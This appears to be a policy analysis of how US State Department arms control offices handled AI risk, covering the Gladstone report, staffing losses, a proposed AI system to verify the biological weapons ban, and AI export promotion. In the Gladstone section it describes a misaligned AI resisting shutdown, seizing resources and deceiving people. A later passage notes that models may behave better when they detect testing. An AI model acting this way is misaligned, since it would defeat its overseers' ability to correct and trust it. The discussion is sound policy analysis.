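ISN invited bids for the study on October 26, 2022, in the U.S. State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022). The money came from the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which pays for unusual or urgent projects. Applicants had about a month to propose a "comprehensive assessment" of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, particularly during research and development. The assessment had to cover accidents as well as deliberate harm, "including misalignment", where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. TIME reports that the study was supposed to help ISN decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored.

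The invitation came out five weeks before ChatGPT was released, so ISN was not responding to the public alarm that followed. But Gladstone had already briefed the bureau, and the officials who chose the firm must have had a fair idea of what it would tell them.

### Two dangers

Gladstone delivered its 247-page report in February 2024 and published it on March 11. The first page says that the contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. News reports often correctly called it "government-commissioned", but no part of the government had endorsed it.

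*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of conversations with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials and staff of cloud companies, safety organizations and the leading AI developers. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that his firm had also sought out skeptics, and that at a series of workshops, government experts on weapons of mass destruction had tried to find faults in its recommendations.

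The report concentrates on two dangers. The first is weaponization, such as using AI to design a biological weapon or to find and exploit unknown software flaws. The second is loss of control. VentureBeat quotes the argument that a misaligned system would be dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer". Suppose a company tells a very capable system to maximize profits. The system could earn more if it stayed on and controlled more money and computers, so it might try to avoid being switched off and to gain those resources, and it might deceive people who stood in the way. It would have the same reasons to do these things if it were given most other goals.

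Harris and colleagues thought that competition made both dangers worse, because a developer that stopped to improve its safety or security could fall behind. Weak security would also let a foreign government steal an American model and use it against the United States. ISN had dealt with the theft of dangerous technology before, but loss of control was new to it, because technologies such as uranium centrifuges don't resist being switched off.

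### The plan

Harris and colleagues proposed five "lines of effort", in roughly this order.

| Step | Main measures | Who would face new limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interim safeguards, within one to three years | An observatory to follow advanced AI; temporary safety rules for developers, with a task force to oversee them; export controls on chips and other supplies | American developers and foreign buyers |
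| Government capacity | Working groups across agencies; training for officials; a list of warning signs; contingency plans | Nobody |
| Research | Public money for safety research; technical standards | Nobody at first |
| Licensing, after four years or more | A new agency to license advanced AI; civil and criminal liability; emergency powers | Mainly American developers |
| International rules | Safeguards in international law; an agency to verify them; joint controls on AI supplies with allies | Countries that accept the rules, and those that the allies refuse to supply |

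The plan puts export controls first because, if rivals could not easily get advanced chips, the United States could slow its own companies without immediately losing its lead. American companies would have had to accept licensing before the United States had secured similar rules abroad, a much larger sacrifice than anything in the Declaration.

The authors measured safety by "breakout" time, the time somebody would need to train from scratch a system equal to the best existing one. A longer breakout time gives a government more chance to notice and respond. As an example, they described a set of rules under which matching GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would take at least 18 months even under worst-case assumptions.

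The example sorted models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, a detailed review by a writer who shares many of the concerns raised in the report, lists the thresholds. Light rules would begin at 10²³ operations. From 10²⁴, a developer would need to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from leaking. Nobody could train a model with 10²⁵ operations or more for the time being. A smaller model could move into the 10²⁴ class by scoring 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

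### The 10²⁵ limit in 2026

GPT-4 was already over the limit when the report came out, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 running at 40 percent of that speed does 4 × 10¹⁹ per second and reaches 10²⁵ in just under three days. The leading developers of 2026 have newer chips and train for much longer. They seldom publish their totals, but the example would almost certainly have outlawed all of their best models. The exam score is even more outdated, since some models that run on a laptop now exceed 70 percent.

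One of the report's authors replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". The report says that regulators should set their own thresholds and update them. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but argued that readers will treat such numbers as a proposal anyway, and that an example should be the number its authors would choose if they had to choose now. He thought the lowest realistic limit for an outright ban was 10²⁷. One of his readers calculated that Meta could reach even that limit within a year by using half of the 350,000 chips it was expected to have.

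Raising the limit does not solve the whole problem. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, and a law that rationed computing would give them another reason to do so. A dangerous model may therefore one day fit under a limit that once seemed strict. So a regulator might need to raise the limit to allow ordinary products and lower it to catch dangerous ones. The study partly anticipated this. According to TIME, it said compute limits might eventually become impractical and suggested that an agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though it conceded that this could harm American industry and prove unworkable.

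Companies have released many models above 10²⁵ since GPT-4, and none has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. The example limit was probably too strict for that generation of models, but their record is much weaker evidence against having any limit at all.

### Thin evidence and severe remedies

Mowshowitz mostly agreed with the report's picture of the AI industry but thought it would not convince an informed skeptic. To show that developers were unprepared for loss of control, the report relied on accounts from three unnamed people out of about 200 interviewed. One account described a leading developer testing autonomous systems without any monitoring, even though it did not understand their abilities well. Readers could not tell whether the other interviewees agreed, and Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of all interviewees thought their own company was unprepared.

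Hiding names is reasonable because employees who criticize their company may lose their jobs, but the report could still have included totals. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that his team wanted to hear from skeptics, which would also be more persuasive if readers could see what the skeptics said.

The report's probabilities had a similar weakness, in that they are better evidence of how frightened some insiders were than of how great the danger was. In one set of private estimates, people put the chance of an AI catastrophe during 2024 alone at between 4 and 20 percent. Mowshowitz found the question strange because it asked about "global and irreversible" effects, which might include an election that AI helped to swing. No obvious catastrophe happened that year, but this does little to show that the estimates were wrong, since even the highest left an 80 percent chance of a quiet year.

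Most critics objected to the remedies. The report recommended that officials consider making it a crime, possibly punishable by prison, to publish the weights of powerful models. The proposed agency could suspend licenses in an emergency and order a general halt, though companies could sue for their losses if the order was unjustified. Greg Allen of CSIS, responding to a summary from TIME, called a legal limit on training "extremely unlikely" without an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would just move open development to Europe.

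Edouard Harris said the authors had looked hard for an alternative to that ban. But a developer cannot recall a published model, and other people can cheaply remove its safeguards. "At that point, good luck, all you can do is just take the damage," he told TIME. This argument is strong for models that are dangerous, but weaker for models at the level of the example's thresholds, including ones that people were already using every day.

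Gladstone admitted in the report that some recommendations "may be flawed" and needed checking by specialists. But Mowshowitz thought it had left out the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments often regulate badly and that large companies may come to control their regulator. Gladstone also had a commercial interest in its recommendation that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI, since that was its business. This doesn't make the advice wrong, as many officials did need the education.

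### What ISN did next

The State Department never told TIME whether it had added AI to ISN's list of risks, but the bureau soon began offering much more money for work on AI.

On April 1, 2024, three weeks after Gladstone published its report, ISN announced a $2 million project in the U.S. State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024). The project was meant to prevent thefts and leaks from AI developers that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The State Department wanted to bring experts together to agree on good security practices, then test them at a developer outside the United States.

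Three weeks is too short for a department to design a project in response to a report. But Gladstone had also written a survey of AI technology for the same study in 2023, with sections on risks and on the main developers, so ISN probably already knew its views. The new project fits those views, since theft was one of Gladstone's main concerns, but it would also suit any nonproliferation bureau, with or without Gladstone's influence.

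Later in 2024, ISN offered another $4 million through the State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*. These models help chemists and biologists design molecules. A model that searches for new medicines can also find poisons as potent as nerve agents, so the bureau wanted researchers to test such models for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

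This work continued after the 2025 merger. ACN offered the same amount in a 2026 edition of *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, with a deadline in July. The bureau now seeks safeguards that still work when a model's weights are public, a more demanding standard than in 2024. It also wants them to be "minimally burdensome". In 2024, the bureau had told applicants to build on the AI principles of the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly wealthy democracies. The 2026 edition instead requires that the results "protect national security".

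The two 2024 projects offered 24 times as much money as the Gladstone study, but neither was about loss of control. ISN had asked about accidents and misalignment in 2022, then put its larger sums into theft and weapons, the dangers closest to its usual work. Some of this work could benefit China as well as the United States, since a safeguard against nerve agents protects Chinese citizens too. Another ISN program was closer to seeking a U.S. advantage. Its State Department notice listed AI among technologies with uses in weapons of mass destruction that ISN wanted to protect from "licit or illicit transfer", so ISN was concerned about legal sales as well as smuggling.

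### Congress, the White House and the authors

In June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) announced a guide for lawmakers, based on the report, that urged them to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. By then, Beall had left to start Americans for AI Safety, a political fund that wanted Congress to pass an AI safety law by the end of 2024, but Congress did not pass one.

The White House does not seem to have adopted the plan either. In October 2023, before the report was finished, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the order did not forbid training them. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some of the report's ideas, such as export controls on chips, remain American policy in some form, but they were policy before Gladstone recommended them.

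Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that officials had taken the risks seriously before ChatGPT, even if they did not know what to do, and that the subject became polarized afterward. If so, the timing was unlucky, because ISN commissioned the study when few people in Washington had a fixed opinion on AI, and by the time it arrived, large companies were spending heavily to argue for light regulation.

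Gladstone went on to work for the military. Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence* lists an Air Force contract with the firm that received only one offer and should run until June 2028. Gladstone had already described itself as the first company to supply the Air Force with an application based on GPT-4. Helping the Air Force use AI is consistent with wanting limits on the most dangerous systems, but the firm now has a customer that might not welcome those limits.

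The Harrises did not publicly name the ISN officials who had listened to them, so outsiders can't tell whether those officials were still in the department after the 2025 layoffs.

### A second study from the same month

In October 2022, the month of ISN's invitation, Under Secretary Jenkins asked the International Security Advisory Board to study how AI would affect arms control, nonproliferation and verification. The board is a standing panel of outside scientific, military, diplomatic and political experts. Edwin Dorn, an under secretary of defense under Bill Clinton, chaired it. The board finished its 68-page report in October 2023, and the department released it on November 16, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*.

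The board concluded that AI was "likely to lower barriers" to developing biological and chemical weapons. A weapons program normally has to make and test many candidate substances, and AI could reduce that work by predicting which ones are worth trying. The board was unsure how soon this might happen. It also found that the US government had no agreed approach to the combination of AI and biotechnology.

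The board was more hopeful about nuclear weapons, because AI could search large amounts of data for early signs of a secret program, such as a change in the kind of research a country's scientists are doing. It wanted State to work with the intelligence agencies on such methods. It also recommended closer ties with biotechnology companies, and talks with allies to agree on the risks and on ways to reduce misuse. On exports, it warned that a country unable to buy advanced chips could still rent computing power through the cloud. Dorn wrote that the department would have to make "fundamental changes", and the board also gave some advice on staffing.

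The board treated AI mainly as something that would make the department's existing work easier or harder. The findings Nextgov reported cover what governments and terrorists might do with AI, but not the possibility of a system escaping human control. The board's main recommendations didn't require American developers to stop building anything, so a department could adopt them without a fight with the Pentagon or the AI industry. ISN's later projects on theft and molecular models resemble the board's agenda more than Gladstone's, although the bureau may have reached the same priorities on its own.

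### Does paying for a study reveal what an office wants?

The Gladstone study is decent evidence that some officials in ISN took loss of control seriously. They used the word "misalignment" in a public notice before ChatGPT was released, when they could expect little political reward for it. If they had only wanted to look responsible, they could have chosen people less likely to reach alarming conclusions, but they gave the work to people who were known to be worried.

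But the study cost only an eighth of what ISN offered for its next AI project, and the disclaimer meant that the department didn't have to defend its contents. The decision may also have involved only a few people. The Harrises had found one receptive team, and the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund existed to pay for projects that didn't fit elsewhere.

The bureau could have wanted a new mission as well as safety. If ISN added AI to its list of risks, it could ask for more staff, more money and a place in interagency meetings. A frightening report would support those requests even if no one there believed it. This motive could still help safety, because an office whose budget depends on a danger has a reason to keep warning about it. But the office will tend to emphasize the dangers it has the tools to deal with. ISN had tools against smugglers and weapons programs, but none for making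 an American company's model do what the company intended.

For the same reason, ISN's failure to act on most of the plan is weak evidence about its aims. Only Congress could have created a licensing agency, and the Commerce Department was mainly responsible for export controls on chips. But the State Department had a say in those controls and could have proposed talks with other governments on the international rules. There is no public sign that ISN urged other departments to accept a limit on American developers.

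## Do these offices have the technical knowledge that AI requires?

Arms control diplomats need to know enough about AI to notice when a claim about it is wrong, or true but irrelevant. They don't need to be able to build an AI system, just as few nuclear negotiators could have built a bomb.

Suppose a foreign government promises to field only target-recognition software that is right 98 percent of the time. An American diplomat should ask which images the testers used and whether the developers had already trained the software on them. If they had, the software might have scored well mainly because it had memorized those images.

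Writing definitions takes similar knowledge. If China proposed that neither country use AI in missile warning, American negotiators would have to know that software for filtering noise out of radar signals may already use machine learning. A definition that was too broad would ban this software, while one that was too narrow might permit an AI system that alerts the president to an attack. Someone would also have to work out how to check compliance. Inspectors could examine the warning computers, but operators could change the software after they left, so the two sides might need a tamper-proof record of every version. If a Chinese engineer said that such a record was impossible, the American delegation would need someone who could tell whether this was true.

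### What nuclear negotiators could rely on

Under New START, American inspectors could visit Russian missile bases at short notice. The Russians covered the warheads on a missile, and the inspectors counted the bumps under the cover. If the Russians said a bump was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how agencies divided this work. The State Department negotiated, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran the inspection teams, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) developed the tools with the national laboratories.

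A diplomat with a question about neutron detectors could therefore ask people who had worked with them for decades. This was fairly cheap, partly because the laboratories already employed weapons scientists for other reasons. NNSA spent about $4 million on verification research in 2020 and about $24 million in 2022.

Congress also helped build the offices' technical knowledge. A 1989 law, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Arms control verification*, required ACDA to keep a database of verification methods. It mentioned nuclear, conventional, chemical and space weapons but not biological weapons or software. The Foreign Service Journal noted in 2009 that the United States was the only government that published reports on whether others were keeping their arms control agreements. Congress required those reports, so the government spent decades building the expertise to write them.

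Even so, State depended on what other agencies chose to develop. NNSA officials told GAO that neither State nor anyone else had dictated which technologies they worked on. More intrusive tools, such as devices that measure a weapon's radiation, might have needed another five to ten years of development.

Diplomats working on AI have no comparable support. Much of the best technical knowledge about AI is held by companies, which have their own views on regulation and many customers besides the government. This knowledge also goes out of date faster. A neutron detector from 2010 would still work on a warhead today, but a test designed for the AI models of 2023 may be of little use for those of 2026.

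### How State loses its specialists

The best staffing numbers come from the 2005 merger, which GAO's *State Department* (2009) examined. The first four rows compare October 2004 with late 2008, and the last two give a senior official's figures for before and after the merger.

| Staffing in the affected bureaus | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All staff positions | 440 | 434 |
| Foreign Service positions | 48 | 43 |
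| Share of Foreign Service positions vacant | 17% | 28% |
| Share of civil service positions vacant | 10% | 17% |
| Staff on strategic arms talks with Russia | 22 | 4 |
| Staff on multilateral arms control | 28 | 18 |

Total staffing hardly changed, but some subjects lost most of their people. The senior official cited the drop from 22 to 4 as a success, because three offices had been working on the same talks. The office that dealt with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also lost 9 of its 14 staff in the merger. The losses did not stop State from negotiating New START soon afterward, but it could call on nuclear specialists in other agencies.

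Diplomats had little career incentive to learn the subject. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 percent of the Foreign Service officers in the nonproliferation bureau won promotion, compared with an average of 40 percent a year in the regional bureaus. From 2006 to 2008, only two officers in its successor, ISN, won promotion. The head of a task force on the problem told GAO that officers had few opportunities or incentives to gain the technical experience needed to lead bureaus like ISN. One idea was to require a posting in such a bureau for promotion to the senior ranks, but the department had not acted on it by March 2009.

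The department's inspector general (OIG) later found related problems. The 2014 *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance* recommended, among other things, a multiyear workforce development plan and a planning unit to identify emerging issues. The inspector general lists both recommendations as implemented, but having a plan doesn't show that the bureau hired anyone. In December 2025, State Department OIG (2025) again listed staffing among the department's three main areas of difficulty.

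Most of the people the State Department laid off in July 2025 were civil servants, who are more likely than diplomats to spend a career on one subject. The arms control bureaus relied heavily on civil servants, who filled about 70 percent of the positions there in 2008.

The adviser on chemical and biological weapons who was laid off that July had a doctorate in physical science. The adviser wrote in The Foreign Service Journal that the layoffs had eliminated nearly all working-level federal positions in the office, while equivalent offices in the same bureau lost no one. That September, the Office of Rep. John Garamendi released a letter that cited reports that State had also lost senior experts on nuclear testing and verification, and asked which remaining officials had ever negotiated with Russia or China.

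These were losses of nuclear, chemical and biological expertise. The department does not seem to have published how many people in ACN or ET have a technical background in AI, so ET may have hired some. But it had also laid off AI teams in other offices that summer, which it probably would not have done if it was trying to recruit AI experts.

### Using AI is not the same as understanding it

State has trained roughly 55,000 people to use generative AI over two years and given them StateChat, an internal chatbot, according to *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a Nextgov/FCW page sponsored by two technology companies. Even this sponsored page warns that familiarity "does not necessarily mean confidence".

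Such training is useful for drafting a cable or summarizing a long document. It probably also teaches people that a fluent answer can be false, which is useful to know before a negotiation on military AI. But it is unlikely to explain why a model that refuses dangerous requests may comply with them after someone retrains it on a small set of examples, or why a model may behave better when it can detect that it is being tested. A diplomat who did not know these things might accept a good test result as proof that a system was safe. The 55,000 figure is therefore almost no evidence about whether State could negotiate a limit on AI.

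### An AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons

On September 23, 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance (The Washington Times, 2025). ACN got the job of carrying out this work. The assignment is a good test of the bureau's technical knowledge because Trump had promised a system "that everyone can trust" before anyone had publicly explained how it would work.

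The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly because governments in the early 1970s doubted that inspections could work and thought biological weapons had little military value. Later attempts to add inspections ended when the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. The Carnegie Endowment describes discussions since then as largely stagnant and the treaty as essentially a "gentleman's agreement". According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a skeptical commentary from The Trench, Trump's speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

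A system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention would mostly have to detect intentions, because the convention allows countries to keep dangerous germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The same fermenter can grow anthrax for a vaccine or for a bomb. An AI system would therefore have to look for indirect signs, such as unusual purchases, scientists who suddenly stop publishing, or an outbreak near a military laboratory. It would also have to watch for more than human diseases. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment.

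Detecting an outbreak doesn't establish its cause. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. Software might have detected the cluster of deaths sooner, but the Soviet Union could still have denied the cause and kept inspectors out.

Even an accurate system could also flag mostly innocent sites. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and factories, and 10 of them are secretly working on weapons. If the system correctly flags nine of the 10 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest, it will produce about 109 suspects, of which 100 are innocent. Someone would have to visit the suspects to find the nine weapons sites, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that. The system's real error rate would be almost impossible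 to measure, because historians know of only a few secret weapons programs to test it on.

A less ambitious version might work. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help the convention's members collect, compare and interpret information, though it cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. For example, software could compare the yearly declarations that members are supposed to submit with scientific papers and trade records, and list the discrepancies for diplomats to ask about.

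Even this version would raise the question of whether the United States would accept restraints on itself. A system that relied on public information would have the most data on open countries, so it might flag many American laboratories. Letting other governments follow up on those flags would be a real burden for the United States. If it exempted its own biodefense research, or kept control of the model and its data, other countries would reasonably see the system as a way to accuse rivals.

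In March 2026 DiNanno told senators that ACN was trying to make the system a reality "in the very near term", but he did not describe a design. That September, Lopez Conte's *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament research institute had held discussions on subjects ranging from scientific advice to practical tools. On December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting of the convention's members that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

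More than fourteen months after the speech, the United States does not seem to have published a prototype, a technical description or a list of the data the system would use. Some work may be secret, but other countries are unlikely to trust a system they cannot examine. Politics may explain the lack of progress better than ignorance does, since expertise would not give inspectors a right of entry. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, describes even calls for an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". But an office with strong technical staff could have proposed the modest version by now and explained why the more ambitious one would fail.

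### Borrowing experts

The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of State several ways to get technical help for arms control, each with limits. The Secretary can hire specialists outside the normal civil service rules, borrow staff from other agencies and the military, pay consultants, and accept unpaid work from people of "outstanding ability".

The specialists can't earn more than the top of grade 15 on the federal pay scale, which is less than $200,000 a year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The specialists also can't fill more than 10 percent of the department's arms control positions, or about 35 positions at 2008 staffing levels. Consultants can work only 130 days a year unless the president certifies that the country needs them for longer. Unpaid experts presumably have another income, possibly from a company with a stake in the outcome.

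Most of this work also requires a security clearance, which is normally open only to American citizens. This excludes many AI researchers. A clearance can also take months, so scientists who join the government on fellowships of a year or two may spend much of that time waiting for one and learning how the department works.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, is probably the best place to borrow experts from. Its staff know how models fail, and they could work with the State Department temporarily without leaving government. But the center depends on AI developers' cooperation for much of its access to unreleased models, so its experts may be reluctant to support a limit that the developers strongly oppose.

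The Pentagon's operational test office has less expertise to share than it used to. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had lost nearly 100 civilian posts and that some remaining officers were responsible for programs outside their expertise.

Experts from AI companies know the most about the newest systems but also have the clearest conflict of interest. Suppose State asked one of them to help define which models a treaty should cover. The expert could suggest counting only the computing power used in training, knowing that the company's next model would get most of its abilities in other ways. The suggestion would sound neutral, and a diplomat without technical training might not notice that it favored the company.

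Borrowed experts do not always defend their employers. The laboratory experts who argued against more nuclear tests in 1993 were opposing part of their own laboratories' work. But the laboratories later got money to maintain the weapons in other ways, so a test ban may have hurt their interests less than it first appeared.

State could reduce the risk by making experts disclose their interests and by consulting people from rival companies and universities. But the experts will sometimes disagree, and someone in the department has to decide whom to believe. A few permanent employees who can do that may well be more useful than a larger group of experts on loan.

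### What does an office do when it doesn't know?

Officials who lack technical knowledge might be more cautious about making agreements. An official who can't tell whether a verification plan would work can safely reject it, because nobody gets blamed for an agreement that was never made. But rejecting an agreement leaves the American military free to keep building the weapons it would have covered.

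A lack of technical staff might also make these offices defer to the Pentagon, which has engineers and test data. The Declaration fits this explanation best, since most of it came from the Pentagon's rules. State may have used the Pentagon's language mainly to get its consent, which State would have needed even with technical staff. But an office without such staff would have struggled to write a serious alternative.

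Finally, officials may follow whoever briefs them, as ISN did when it took up catastrophic AI risk after Gladstone's briefings. People worried about AI may welcome this example, but a company selling targeting software could persuade the office in the same way.

When these offices lack technical knowledge, they probably defer most often to the Pentagon, because it takes part in every interagency argument about weapons and most outside briefers do not. Better technical staff could help State win an argument, as the laboratories' experts helped ACDA in 1993, though they would not necessarily make State want restraint. It is unclear whose assessment of an AI system would persuade the Joint Chiefs in the same way.

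## How does promoting American AI exports affect the diplomacy of restraint?

American diplomats who might ask a foreign government to limit its military AI also have to help American companies sell AI to that government. On July 23, 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 100 instructions for federal agencies, and President Trump signed an order on AI exports the same day. According to the Federal Register (2025), the order is meant to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on systems from America's adversaries. The policy is clearly meant to give the United States an advantage, but exports could also spread limits on how governments use AI, because a seller can attach conditions to a sale.

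### What the export program offers

The Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program, which became the American SI Exports Program after the administration adopted the term "super intelligence" in autumn 2026. It promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a customer needs to run AI. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists the layers as hardware, data pipelines and labeling, models, security, and applications. Salesforce's package, for example, runs AI agents on Salesforce's cloud service, using models from Salesforce and other companies, and manages the data with Informatica's software. A foreign tax office could buy the whole system from one group of companies instead of assembling it from several suppliers.

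To apply, companies form a consortium and choose an "anchor member" to lead it and submit the proposal. Foreign companies can join unless they are in China, Hong Kong or Macau or have owners there (Mondaq, *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*). Commerce judges the proposals after consulting State, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House science office (Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, 2025). By the end of June 2026 Commerce had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026).

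A consortium that Commerce selects may get help from American officials winning customers, faster review of its export licenses and referrals to government lenders. The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, warned applicants that selection guarantees none of this. The financing can include loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). With a loan guarantee, the US government repays the bank if the buyer does not. Risk insurance might compensate the owner of a data center if a foreign government seized it.

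The Secretary of State chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which coordinates financing for AI exports among agencies such as the Export-Import Bank. The Commerce Department chooses the export packages, so State does not control the program. But State's arms control officials also report to the Secretary. If ACN thought a sale would help a careless army choose targets, it would have to persuade a Secretary whose job includes getting such sales financed.

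Commerce named the first 33 consortia on November 16, 2026. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). American officials can now offer foreign buyers the consortia's packages from what the government calls a "menu". No buyer seems to have publicly announced a purchase by early December, less than three weeks after the consortia were named. Commerce was due to open a second route on November 30 for consortia that form around a single deal and supply only the layers it needs.

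The largest recent sale of American AI technology seems to have been separate from the program. On November 23, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centers that American companies run in Qatar.

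### Pax Silica

State has a more direct role in Pax Silica, a coalition it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI. Members sign a short, non-binding declaration promising to cooperate on minerals, chips, computing and energy and to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". Early signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

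In August 2026 the State Department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). By July, IANS reported, it had also signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals, partly to reduce Chinese control over supplies.

Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, leads Pax Silica, so it is outside the T family and neither ACN nor ET runs it.

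All six of the early signatories named above had also endorsed the Declaration, but India had not. If India stayed out of the Declaration because it dislikes joining American-led groups, it overcame that dislike to join Pax Silica, which offered access to chips and investment, while the Declaration offered meetings and advice. Trade may therefore be one of the better ways to bring reluctant countries into an agreement on military AI, although Pax Silica's declaration contains no limits on its members' own use of the technology.

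### The work of one embassy

The American embassy in Singapore has reasons to promote both AI exports and restraint in military AI. Singapore endorsed the Declaration, and it also belongs to Pax Silica and is a likely customer for American AI packages. The export program is supposed to use Commerce's officers abroad and State's ambassadors and Foreign Service officers, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

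Suppose an American consortium wants to sell Singapore's defense ministry software that searches drone video for vehicles. The Commerce officer at the embassy would want the ministry to sign before a competitor made an offer. A diplomat who took the Declaration seriously would want the ministry to define what the software was for, test it in tropical weather and train its operators to question its results, which could take months. The ambassador can raise only a few subjects in a meeting with the minister, and would probably raise the sale, because it has a deadline and the consortium is asking about it.

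Export promotion and restraint do not always conflict. A careful buyer will want good test results and documentation anyway, so a consortium that can supply them may have an advantage over a Chinese competitor that can't. If the software runs on the seller's cloud, the seller can also record how people use it and correct faults quickly.

The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration had a line on exports of military AI, but the drafters cut it from the final version. That line would have connected the work of promoting AI exports with the work of urging restraint. An American diplomat in Singapore can still argue for testing and training, which Singapore has endorsed, but has no agreed text on what a seller should require.

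Embassy staff may seldom argue at the moment over whether to promote AI exports or seek limits on military AI. The United States has let the Declaration's meetings lapse and declined to endorse the latest REAIM document, so its diplomats probably have few instructions to ask anyone for such limits. They are currently instructed to promote exports, and companies will notice if they don't.

### Sales with conditions

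The Qatar deal includes what Commerce calls "rigorous security requirements", which cover physical and remote access to the chips and require sellers to check who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control agency, announced stricter rules for other countries in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) on November 15, the day before Commerce named the 33 consortia.

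The rules restrict chip exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Without this limit, a Chinese company that could not import the chips could still train a model on them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because someone is more likely to pass them on from there. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The ambassador in Singapore therefore has to tell Singapore's government both that it is a trusted partner and that its companies might pass chips on to China.

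These conditions restrict who can use American technology, not what they use it for. Qatar's armed forces could presumably train targeting software on the new chips without breaking any condition Commerce has announced. The conditions mainly protect America's advantage by keeping the technology from rivals.

The export rules could still be useful to people who want limits on AI. Better security makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, and records of who rented which chips could help investigators find out who had trained one. The Action Plan also told officials to explore chips that can verify their own location, as Akin Gump notes. Such chips would mainly help to catch smugglers, but inspectors could use the same feature to verify an agreement limiting how much computing power each side had in one place. Arms control staff could have asked for this use to be included in the design. However,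 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rules.

### Who cut off Mythos and Fable?

On June 12, 2026, the US government stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The company needed a license before any foreign national could use them, even one of its own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone.

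The Commerce Department imposed the controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. Reuters called it a White House decision, which may well be true too. Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, named the State Department, which is almost certainly wrong.

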